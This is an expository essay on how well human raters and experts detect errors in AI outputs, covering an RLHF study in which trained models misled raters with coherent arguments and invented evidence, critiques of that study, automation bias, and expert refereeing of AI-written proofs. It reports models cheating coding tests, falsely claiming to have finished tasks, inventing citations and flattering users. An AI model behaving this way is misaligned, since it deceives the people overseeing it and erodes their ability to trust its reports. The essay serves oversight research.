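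The raters kept up their effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the questions, as they had before, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the raters, depending on the setup, so a few gullible people were not responsible for the increase.

The raters' comments suggest that before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more coherent, and their evidence, some of it invented, looked more relevant. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the few tests that raters wrote. In one case, raters spotted the mistake in a program that passed 58% of the official tests but approved the trained model's program, which passed 27%.

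Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. On a subset of 160 questions, these models gave more correct outputs, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The miss rate rose much less than in the main experiment. So reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably make errors harder to see, and the choice of reward makes a large difference.

Like the raters, detection software struggled to identify flawed programs. One method, which reads a model's internal activity, had been tested on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code. There it separated flawed programs from sound ones almost perfectly (area under the ROC curve of 0.99). On the model trained by Wen and colleagues, it did little better than guessing.

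### Reconstructing d′

The paper doesn't report how often raters flagged correct outputs, but we can estimate this for the general reward. About half of the model's answers were correct both before and after training. When exactly half are correct, the share of verdicts that are wrong is the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, so

F = 2 × (share of wrong verdicts) − (miss rate)

The hit rate, H, is 1 minus the miss rate.

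| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| H | 1 − 0.467 = 0.533 | 1 − 0.702 = 0.298 |
| F | 2 × 0.408 − 0.467 = 0.349 | 2 × 0.482 − 0.702 = 0.262 |
| d′ = z(H) − z(F) | 0.08 + 0.39 = 0.47 | −0.53 + 0.64 = 0.11 |
| c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] | 0.15 | 0.58 |

Sensitivity fell from about 0.5 to about 0.1, and the threshold moved towards approval. Before training, a rater's approval lowered the chance that an answer was wrong from 50% to 42%, but after training it lowered the chance only to 49%.

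These figures are approximate, because the miss rates come only from questions that the model got wrong both times. Applied to all the questions, they would imply a 16-point rise in approval, but the actual rise was 9.4. This barely affects the estimates of d′. When half the answers are correct, H − F equals 1 minus twice the share of wrong verdicts, whatever the miss rate. H − F fell from 18 points to 4, which gives nearly the same two values. The threshold c is less certain. To match the reported rise in approval, it would have to be about 0.4 after training.

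The final d′ is also subject to sampling error. With one verdict on each of 250 answers, its 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.4, and the way the researchers sampled and reweighted the questions probably makes it wider. So the raters may have kept a little sensitivity or none.

For the task-specific reward, the same calculation shows d′ falling from about 0.4 to −0.4, assuming half of those answers were also correct. On that assumption, a rater who approved everything would have been wrong 50% of the time, but these raters were wrong 58.5% of the time. Like the viewers who found AI faces more convincing than real ones, they seem to have trusted something that was more common in the wrong answers. For programming, d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.3, assuming about 35% of the programs were correct.

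An ROC curve for each version of the model, plotted from the raters' confidence scores, could give a better estimate, but the paper shows those scores only for wrong outputs.

### The missing stories

Wen and colleagues described their setup as a "standard RLHF pipeline". In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this. They reran the question-answering training with the published code and the general reward. As in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained models almost always chose the same option, A or B, whatever the question.

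Chandna and colleagues then found two faults in the code:

- The model being trained saw only the beginning of each story, which the code cut to roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question.
- The reward model saw the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the story. It had no way to check an argument against the text.

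The model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so there was little left to reward except better-sounding arguments. Always choosing the same option would also explain why accuracy stayed near 50%.

The critics repaired the setup that used the general reward. They gave both models the whole story, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They also had the model reason before it answered, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

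Because they had changed several things at once, Chandna and colleagues ran another version that kept the new model and instructions but withheld the missing text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But even without the story, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. This conflicts with the critics' claim that the two faults entirely explain the original pattern. The older model or its instructions must have contributed too.

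They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how well raters would have judged the repaired model, which still got 28% of the questions wrong. If raters had approved its right and wrong answers at the rates estimated above for the original trained model (74% and 70%), then 27% of the answers they approved would have been wrong. Their approval would still have been almost no evidence that an answer was right, even though the model was much more accurate. The raters might have done much better, since a model that has read the story may give different arguments.

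The critics did not retrain the programming model either, and the faults they found there were milder. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read.

### Were the raters misled by ordinary training?

Wen and colleagues replied in the December 2025 forum version of the critique. They said that flaws in the reward were part of the design, and that the experiment was a "model organism", a system built to show a problem so that researchers can study it. They had not prompted the model to deceive anyone, given it examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving. They added that popular training software often cuts long texts short, and that companies with less computing power than the leading developers may have to accept this. They had withheld the story from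 the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

The last point is partly persuasive, since a rater with three minutes can't read 4,000 words. But that rater can search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The comparison also doesn't explain why the model being trained saw so little of the story. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original paper mentioned neither restriction, so its readers had no reason to think the training was unusual.

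The faults affect how the outputs were produced, but not how the raters judged them. The raters had the passage in front of them and were paid extra for correct verdicts, yet they accepted wrong answers much more often after the model was trained. The experiment is therefore still good evidence that a rater's record on one version of a model may not apply to the next.

It is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such outputs. It shows what can happen when neither the judge nor the model can tell whether an answer is right. Real training sometimes comes close to this, for example when a contractor rates an answer about a software library that both the contractor and the model know poorly. How often this happens is an open question. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say that this has already happened in products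 trained on feedback from users, which they distinguish from ratings by paid annotators.

### Do mistakes concentrate where reviewers are weakest?

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply the selection argument to research done by AI agents. They focus on alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what their developers intend. Some developers hope AI agents will do much of this research and assess whether the next generation of AI is safe.

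Bowkis and colleagues consider tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how far an honesty test predicts an AI system's behaviour outside the test. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice. The researchers argue that this could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no AI agent is trying to sabotage the research.

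Human researchers also want to please reviewers, and journals select papers that reviewers approve of. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains undetected errors, but think that AI research is optimised more strongly for approval. They also point out that in most sciences, later experiments can correct mistakes. But an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error.

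Errors can be concentrated in reviewers' blind spots without being more numerous overall. In the example at the start of this section, the first round of training improved the answers but made the rater's clean verdicts less informative. For a safety assessment, that loss of information may matter more than the improvement, since one hidden error could make the conclusion wrong.

Some of the evidence that Bowkis and colleagues cite shows that models misbehave on hard tasks, but not that the resulting errors are the ones reviewers miss. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of these errors are still fairly easy to catch.

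Invented citations are a closer test because raters can't tell them from real ones without looking them up. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open models from different stages of training. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% in models trained only to predict text and 56.7% in those trained further to be useful assistants. A simple scoring model that used only surface features of the citations, not whether they existed, scored the assistants' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

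Later models invented more sources, as we would expect if training had rewarded the appearance of evidence, but Naboulsi concludes only that this explanation is possible. Contrary to the study's prediction, the increase was not concentrated on the questions where inventing a source was most tempting. Another possible explanation is that the later models have learned to follow instructions, including requests for sources they can't supply. Researchers would have to change the reward during training to separate these explanations.

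*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF. RLHF raised the share of responses with a top rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased four kinds of misleading language, including vague wording and unverified claims. A rater might notice vague wording and still give a high score, so these results don't measure how often raters missed it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes one way the ratings themselves could be at fault. If people prefer answers that accept their premises, a reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and training can then make a model more willing to agree with false premises.

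Users sometimes prefer the less accurate assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had about 400 people discuss policy questions with it or use it for feedback on emails. In a separate benchmark where users pressed it to accept wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the version told to agree with users. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other two, whose ratings did not differ significantly despite the gap in their accuracy.

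Training on those ratings would have favoured both less accurate versions over the most accurate one. But the participants weren't checking facts, and the policy questions had no agreed answer, so the study doesn't measure how well they could detect errors. The different versions were also produced by instructions, not by training.

None of these studies directly tests whether RLHF concentrates errors in raters' blind spots. A direct test could train copies of one model with rewards based on expert ratings, hurried ratings or actual correctness. Each copy would need all the information required to answer. At each stage of training, the same kind of raters would judge correct and incorrect outputs, and the researchers would calculate H, F and d′ separately for different kinds of error. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, the errors left after training on hurried ratings would mostly be kinds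 that the raters were bad at catching from the start. The researchers would also need raters with more time or better tools, because new raters working under the same conditions would probably share the old ones' blind spots. In Wen and colleagues' study, the trained models' arguments misled raters who had not supplied the training ratings.

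## Fact-checking AI statements with an AI assistant

An AI assistant can look up sources for raters or point out possible errors, as CriticGPT did for OpenAI's contractors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which AI-written critiques of summaries helped people find about 50% more flaws. If raters with an assistant flag outputs they had passed when working alone, their own limits may explain the earlier verdicts, but that depends on how the assistant changed their judgments.

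### Three effects of an assistant

An assistant can make raters better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones, make them readier to flag anything, or lead them to copy its verdict whether it is right or wrong. Suppose raters working alone flag 60% of flawed outputs and 30% of sound ones, and are then given an assistant that flags 80% of flawed outputs and 20% of sound ones. In the last column of the table, they copy its verdict half the time and otherwise judge as they did alone.

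| Outputs that raters flag | No help | More sensitive | Readier to flag | Copying half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, assistant flags them | 60% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Flawed, assistant misses them | 60% | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| Sound, assistant passes them | 30% | 25% | 40% | 15% |
| Sound, assistant flags them | 30% | 25% | 40% | 65% |
| All flawed outputs (H) | 60% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| All sound outputs (F) | 30% | 25% | 40% | 25% |
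| d′ | 0.78 | 1.20 | 0.78 | 1.20 |

Hits rise by the same amount in all three cases, but false alarms rise only if raters have become more willing to flag. Greater sensitivity and copying produce the same overall H, F and d′. A tester can tell them apart only by separately examining the outputs the assistant got wrong, where copying makes raters worse than they were alone.

Psychologists call over-reliance on a machine's advice automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss problems the machine did not flag. In the table, copying the assistant raises the false alarm rate from 30% to 65% on sound outputs it flags and halves the hit rate on flaws it misses.

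If the assistant has made raters better at spotting flaws, they had been overlooking flaws that they can recognise with help. If raters are copying the assistant, they had also been missing real flaws, but they may still be unable to see them. If they have only become more willing to flag flaws, they may have already noticed them without reporting them.

### Checking sentences from Gemini

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested several kinds of help for raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters recruited online, who were not selected for fact-checking skill, searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate.

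Three people from a separate pool trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the ground truth. If two of the three missed an error, a rater who caught it would be marked wrong.

The researchers also trained a version of Gemini to check the sentences. It split each one into separate claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted results. The most common verdict among the remaining runs was its answer, and the share of those runs that agreed was its confidence.

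| Who judged | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| People's majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people's majority vote where it was unsure | 89.3% |
| AI, with aided people's majority vote where it was unsure | 91.3% |

(An appendix gives 84.7% for the people's majority vote, which is still below the AI's accuracy.) Combining the two worked because the people's majority vote was more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence. The majority vote was right on 71.3% of them and the AI on only 60.5%.

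Jain and colleagues then tried nine forms of help, each with a different group of about 70 raters. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
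| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much better when it was right and much worse when it was wrong, as they would if they were copying it. Neither warning them that the AI could be mistaken nor offering them a bonus for accuracy prevented this. Raters who saw only search results and quotations did better when the AI was right and not significantly worse when it was wrong. This was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy.

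Another group of raters saw one AI argue for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate". They did not over-rely on the AI, but they were right only 64.9% of the time. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the text because there was so much of it.

The paper reports accuracy but not H and F, so the gain from quotations might not be a gain in sensitivity. Suppose three-quarters of the difficult sentences were accurate. Raters who flagged 65% of the inaccurate sentences and 32% of the accurate ones would be right 67% of the time. If they became more reluctant to flag sentences and flagged only 47% and 18%, respectively, they would be right 73% of the time with almost the same d′ (about 0.85). Separate error rates for accurate and inaccurate sentences would show whether sensitivity improved.

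### When practice replaced the assistant

Practice may also have contributed to the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, which weakens the evidence that the assistant helped. The unaided votes came from the first experiment, and the aided votes came from a later one that was open to everyone who had taken part before.

In the last round, experienced raters worked with and without help over the same period. Individual unaided raters judged 74.1% of the difficult sentences correctly, up from 67.3%, and raters given quotations did not do significantly better. Combining the AI with raters' majority votes gave 90.3% accuracy when the raters had no help and 90.5% when they had quotations. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence did worse than unaided raters, judging 70.0% of the difficult sentences correctly.

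Many of the earlier mistakes therefore reflected the raters' limits, but experience seems to have removed about as many of them as the quotations had. The raters who came back may also have been better than those who left.

### When following the assistant pays

Over-reliance can still raise accuracy if the assistant is usually right. In the DeepMind experiment, seeing the assistant's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points when the assistant was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, this help would raise overall accuracy whenever the assistant was right more than about 53% of the time, though raters would be worse at catching its mistakes.

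*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that reviewers gained more from an AI assistant's correct advice than they lost from its mistakes. They were reviewing default judgments, which courts issue against people who don't respond to a lawsuit, and they followed some of the assistant's wrong recommendations but caught most of them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), by contrast, people who saw an AI explanation trusted the AI more and became worse at detecting its errors.

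Researchers don't always mean the same thing by over-reliance. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two candidate answers to difficult questions. This made them more accurate where the model was right but not where it was wrong, and the paper calls the difference over-reliance. The quotations in the DeepMind study had almost the same effect, but Jain and colleagues call that result ideal. When the assistant is wrong, people who copy it should do worse than they did alone. If people only fail to improve, they may have lacked useful information.

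### Did people check the model or defer to it?

People can also outperform a model without being able to detect its mistakes. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported an encouraging result for scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't judge well alone. Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions, either alone or after chatting with a model. Some were exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Others were about a story of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that left too little time to read it.

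| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

The results come from only four people for each kind of question. Bowman and colleagues recruited five for each, but dropped one person per group who did better alone than the model did. They also told participants the correct answer after every question, which doesn't happen when people supervise AI on questions whose answers nobody knows.

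Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the conversations and suggests that, on the exam questions, people may simply have answered by themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. They sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and did best when they sent none. The pattern also appeared in a repeat of the study with a stronger model.

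The message counts are weak evidence by themselves, because people might also cross-examine the model for longer on harder questions. But some arithmetic shows that the simple strategy would have been enough. If people know the answers to 43% of the questions and guess the rest, they will get 57% right. If instead they take the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, their total will be

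0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.75

This matches the observed 75%, even though the calculation assumes that people can't recognise any errors on questions they don't already know the answer to. The calculation may overestimate the strategy's accuracy, since the model was probably less accurate on the questions that people found hard.

The same calculation gives 72% for the story questions, below the observed 77%. Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between the number of messages and accuracy on these questions, and point out that people could hardly know the answers without having read the story. Some participants did real checking by asking the model for quotations and looking them up in the story, which resembles the kind of help that worked best at DeepMind.

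### Why the advantage shrinks

Let k be the share of questions that a person knows and m the model's accuracy, and suppose the model is equally accurate on questions the person does and doesn't know. The person and model together get k + (1 − k)m right, so their advantage over the model alone is

k(1 − m)

When k is 43%, the advantage is 18 percentage points for a model that is right 57% of the time, 11 points at 75% and 2 points at 95%. It would disappear if the model learned everything the person knows, because all its remaining errors would be on questions where the person defers. Harder questions also shrink the advantage, because they reduce k. A person who can judge an argument on an unfamiliar subject would still be useful, but this strategy doesn't test that ability.

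### Two experiments on unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues therefore ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer alone. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (a constructed language), and each had two possible answers. In both experiments, the model's answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

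In the preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them also saw AI-written arguments for both answers. The longer version of *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% afterwards, which was still worse than the model. Those who saw both arguments got 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. In an exploratory analysis, they did better when the model's original answer was wrong.

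Participants rejected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers (38%). Their overall accuracy implies that they also failed to accept about 18% of its right answers, for a d′ of about 0.6. Of all the model's answers, 25% were wrong, compared with 20% of those the participants accepted. In 20 of the 72 cases where they rejected a wrong answer, the model had supported the right answer during the chat, so they may not have had to detect an error. In another 40, they drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies. They might find fewer contradictions with a more consistent model.

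The main experiment gave people more time and access to the web. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes on research without using AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also got a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

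The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it got 74%, a difference that was not significant. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research even when the answer was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Some people who found no contrary evidence took that as support for the AI. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

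*Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation can reduce over-reliance. The freelancers did give an initial estimate, but people who know nothing about a subject have little reason to stick to their first guess.

Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who used only web search and never saw GPT-4's answers. They got 73% right, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. The comparison is only suggestive because the group was small and not randomly assigned. But an independent rater who is right 73% of the time is a much better check on GPT-4 than someone who copies its answers and is right 75% of the time. If the independent rater's errors are unrelated to the model's, an answer they agree on has an 11% chance of being wrong, compared with 25% for the copier, who always agrees with the model.

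### When help finds nothing more

If an assistant doesn't help raters find more flaws, there may be no more to find, or the assistant may share the raters' blind spots or fail to direct them to the right evidence. In the freelancers' experiment, GPT-4 wrote both the answers and the research questions. For the 12 answers it got wrong, experts judged that on average only 39% of its research questions were likely to help a non-expert find the right answer. The freelancers did not improve with this assistant, but better guidance might have helped them.

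The likelihood ratio for a clean verdict from aided raters depends on how often they would have flagged a flaw. Suppose they recheck 1,000 answers that unaided raters passed, and flag none. If a separate test shows that they catch 60% of the flaws that unaided raters miss, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.5% of the 1,000 answers are flawed. If they catch only 2%, the limit is 15%. The test has to include the kinds of flaws that might remain, such as wrong assumptions that the assistant shares with the raters.

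### Asking where the error is

Researchers can learn more from raters by asking them to locate a flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of sound and flawed long-form solutions to problems in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban. For most of the collection, experts marked where the reasoning goes wrong or described the error. In one part, experts labeled about 4,000 sentences.

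A rater who can't see any flaws but marks half of all solutions as flawed at random will give the right verdict on half of the flawed ones. If the rater must also pick the faulty step out of ten, the success rate drops to 5%. Raters who become more willing to flag solutions will also have trouble naming the right step. Someone who copies an assistant's verdict won't know where the error is either, unless the assistant has pointed it out.

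Recchia and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and used another AI model to judge whether each error the tested models named matched the experts' description. On the science problems, GPT-4o judged whether a solution was sound about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini did, but it was clearly worse at naming the error, a difference that scoring only the verdicts would not have shown.

| Flawed material | Best model named the error | Human experts named the error |
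|---|---|---|
| Medical solutions | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason | 40% | 26% |

The medical figure for humans comes from a single clinician. Some of the low scores may also reflect disagreement about how to describe an error, so a mismatch doesn't prove that someone noticed no error. Even when Recchia and colleagues gave o3 both the correct and the flawed solutions to science problems, its answer about the first error matched that of the people who wrote the solutions only 79% of the time.

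The arguments in the last row are the hardest to catch with a test that scores only verdicts. An assistant might correctly say that a program has a bug but blame the wrong line. A rater who believed the assistant would get full marks for rejecting the program, and might then change code that was working.

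## Mathematical proofs read by experts and checked by computer

A mathematical proof can also reach a true conclusion by a faulty argument. Its correctness, like that of a drug dose, doesn't depend on readers' opinions. But nobody can tell from a chatbot's answer what a drug will do to a patient. A proof has to give all the reasons for its conclusion, so the page contains everything that determines whether it is correct, apart from the results it cites.

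Mathematicians also read proofs in a way that makes it more informative when they find no flaws. A referee (an expert who reviews work for a journal) should treat each step as a gap until they see why it follows. A referee who does this won't pass a proof merely because nothing looked wrong. Referees sometimes read less carefully, but a computer can check some proofs independently of any reader.

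### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own unpublished research. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on ten problems from fields as different as geometry and probability. The mathematicians who contributed the problems had solved each one in at most eight pages and kept the solutions off the internet. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. University teams built the other three, which make many calls to publicly available models.

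The editors hid which system had written each solution and recruited three specialists for each problem. Two or three of them refereed each solution, mostly at a two-day meeting in June 2026. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor only if the referees would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone checking the correction. Otherwise, the solution needed major revisions or deserved rejection. A correct, comprehensible proof could not fail for bad writing or missing citations.

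| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. A technical fault kept ProofCouncil from answering one problem, and Momus's developers reported that timeouts had corrupted parts of its run.

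Abouzaid and colleagues published the referees' recommendations but no overall rate of disagreement. A later study suggests that the referees seldom disagreed about which solutions should fail. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used the referee reports to build a test for AI systems that check proofs. They left out Momus's solutions and kept only those that every referee had failed or every referee had called essentially flawless, which left 13 flawed proofs and 3 sound ones. The editors had also failed exactly 13 solutions from the three remaining systems, so the referees must have agreed unanimously on failing all 13.

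The referees agreed less about how good the passing solutions were. The editors passed 16 solutions from the same three systems, but only three of the 16 got the top grade from every referee. For example, one referee called ProofCouncil's solution to the first problem essentially flawless, while another asked for minor revisions. Scientific American reported that some answers were on the edge of the pass mark, which made the final scores slightly uncertain. The referees could also ask one another to clarify mathematical points, so their verdicts weren't fully independent.

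### Flaws that took an expert to see

The rejected proofs show what the referees could notice. One problem was to determine when a weighted sum of random zeros and ones is likely enough to reach its average. The UCLA system's proof relied on a lemma (an intermediate result) that it attributed to earlier papers, but the referees constructed a counterexample to the lemma. ChatGPT used a similar lemma for the same problem, and the referees recognised that a slightly weaker version of it would imply an unproved conjecture.

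For a geometry problem, ChatGPT cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but the paper contained no such theorem. All three referees noticed the false citation.

The subtlest of these errors was in ChatGPT's answer to a problem about an equation with random noise. The answer cited a result that holds "almost everywhere", meaning at all points except a set with probability zero, and used it as if it held everywhere. Those exceptional points were the main difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a non-expert would have found the error hard to isolate.

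The referees often found that AI solutions explained the routine steps at length but rushed through the hardest one, sometimes with a phrase such as "standard arguments". An expert who knows which step should be hard can go straight to it, but pages of correct detail might reassure a less experienced reader.

These rejections show that the referees could detect serious flaws, but not how often they missed them. The referees' verdicts were the ground truth, so a flawed proof that they all accepted would count as a success. Some of the proofs that passed were also hard to read. One referee who accepted the UCLA system's solution to a problem about lattices warned that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

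### Estimating how often experts miss an error

When two people grade the same proofs, their disagreements give a rough estimate of how often they make mistakes. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, collected 5,062 AI-written proofs, mostly for high-school competition problems. Thirteen judges graded them, all of whom had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. If each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other and equally often on sound and flawed proofs, then

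(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

which gives a p of about 5%.

But Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error, so the judges probably missed flaws more often than they raised false alarms. Suppose they raised no false alarms at all. Overall, 57% of the proofs were marked incorrect, so π·H = 0.57, where π is the share of proofs that are flawed and H is the hit rate. The judges would disagree only when one caught a flaw and the other missed it:

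2π·H(1 − H) = 0.096

Dividing by 2π·H gives a miss rate (1 − H) of about 8%. On this assumption, about 12% of the proofs a judge passed would be flawed, compared with 7% if both kinds of mistake were equally common.

The mathematicians' 8% miss rate is much lower than that of the *British Medical Journal*'s reviewers, who missed about 70% of the major errors planted in medical papers. But the mathematicians only had to find one fatal error in each proof, while the reviewers were scored on every error separately.

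The true miss rate could be higher than 8%, because a flaw that both judges miss causes no disagreement. AI systems can sometimes expose these flaws. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) describes a method that rejects a proof if any of several AI checks reports an error. When stronger models rejected proofs that the dataset labeled correct, the label was wrong in most cases.

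### Agreeing that a proof is wrong but not why

Graders agree much more about whether an answer is right than about what is wrong with its reasoning. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), several mathematicians graded AI answers to the same 18 research-level questions, giving 144 comparisons between pairs of graders.

| What the graders judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the end result was correct | 93.7% |
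| Whether the answer contained invented facts | 74.4% |
| Whether it contained a calculation error | 70.4% |
| Whether its logic was wrong | 66.7% |

The 66.7% agreement is less impressive than it looks, since two graders who each marked 40% of answers at random as having faulty logic would agree 52% of the time. Some disagreements about overall scores arose because a second grader wrongly rejected a solution, not knowing that a result it cited was real. Schmitt and colleagues expect this to happen less with their main graders, who wrote the questions and know the subject better.

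Graders can often check a final answer against a known one without following the argument. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* that guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving it. In the Open Proof Corpus, the score of OpenAI's o3 model fell by almost 30% when its proofs had to be correct as well as its final answers, while the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by only 8%.

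Even when graders agree that a proof is wrong, they may have different steps in mind. If a grader spots the real gap in 60% of flawed proofs and, independently, objects to a sound step in half of all proofs, the grader will reject 80% of the flawed proofs, but a quarter of those rejections will be for the wrong reason alone. Two such graders, judging independently, would both reject a flawed proof 64% of the time but both find the real gap only 36% of the time, so their agreement would overstate how well they find flaws. Asking graders to locate the error, as FindTheFlaws does, shows which rejections are based on the real gap.

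Barkallah and colleagues had GPT-5.5 combine the referees' reports on the 13 flawed proofs into a list of 24 errors, each linked to a passage in the proof. They then asked GPT-5.5 to find the errors. When it read each proof in the ordinary way, it found 54% of them, and 76% of its objections matched an error on the list. When it first rewrote the proof as short, self-contained steps and checked each one separately, it found 66%, and 77% of its objections matched. Repeating the ordinary reading hardly increased the number of errors found, so the repeated readings must have missed mostly the same ones.

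Barkallah and colleagues treat any objection that is not on the list as a false alarm. But a referee who finds a fatal error has little reason to look for more, so some of these objections may be correct. The test also has only three sound proofs, too few to show how often a checker would reject a sound one.

### Proofs that experts first accepted

Experts have also accepted AI proofs and later changed their minds. In February 2026, anyone could attempt the ten problems in First Proof's first batch for about a week before the organisers released their solutions. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and initially thought its attempt at problem 2 was likely to be correct. A few days later, OpenAI said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it now believed the attempt was wrong, based on the organisers' official commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. It did not say which step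 had failed.

Feng, Jung and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) describe a similar reversal in more detail in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*. They ran two versions of Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematical research. Problem 8 was about smoothing a surface made of flat pieces. Three experts read one version's proof quickly, and all judged it correct. On closer reading, at least one found it "sketchy in some important places", with gaps and arguably errors, and the team downgraded it to inadequate. The weakest part was the step extending the smoothing from the surface's corners along its edges.

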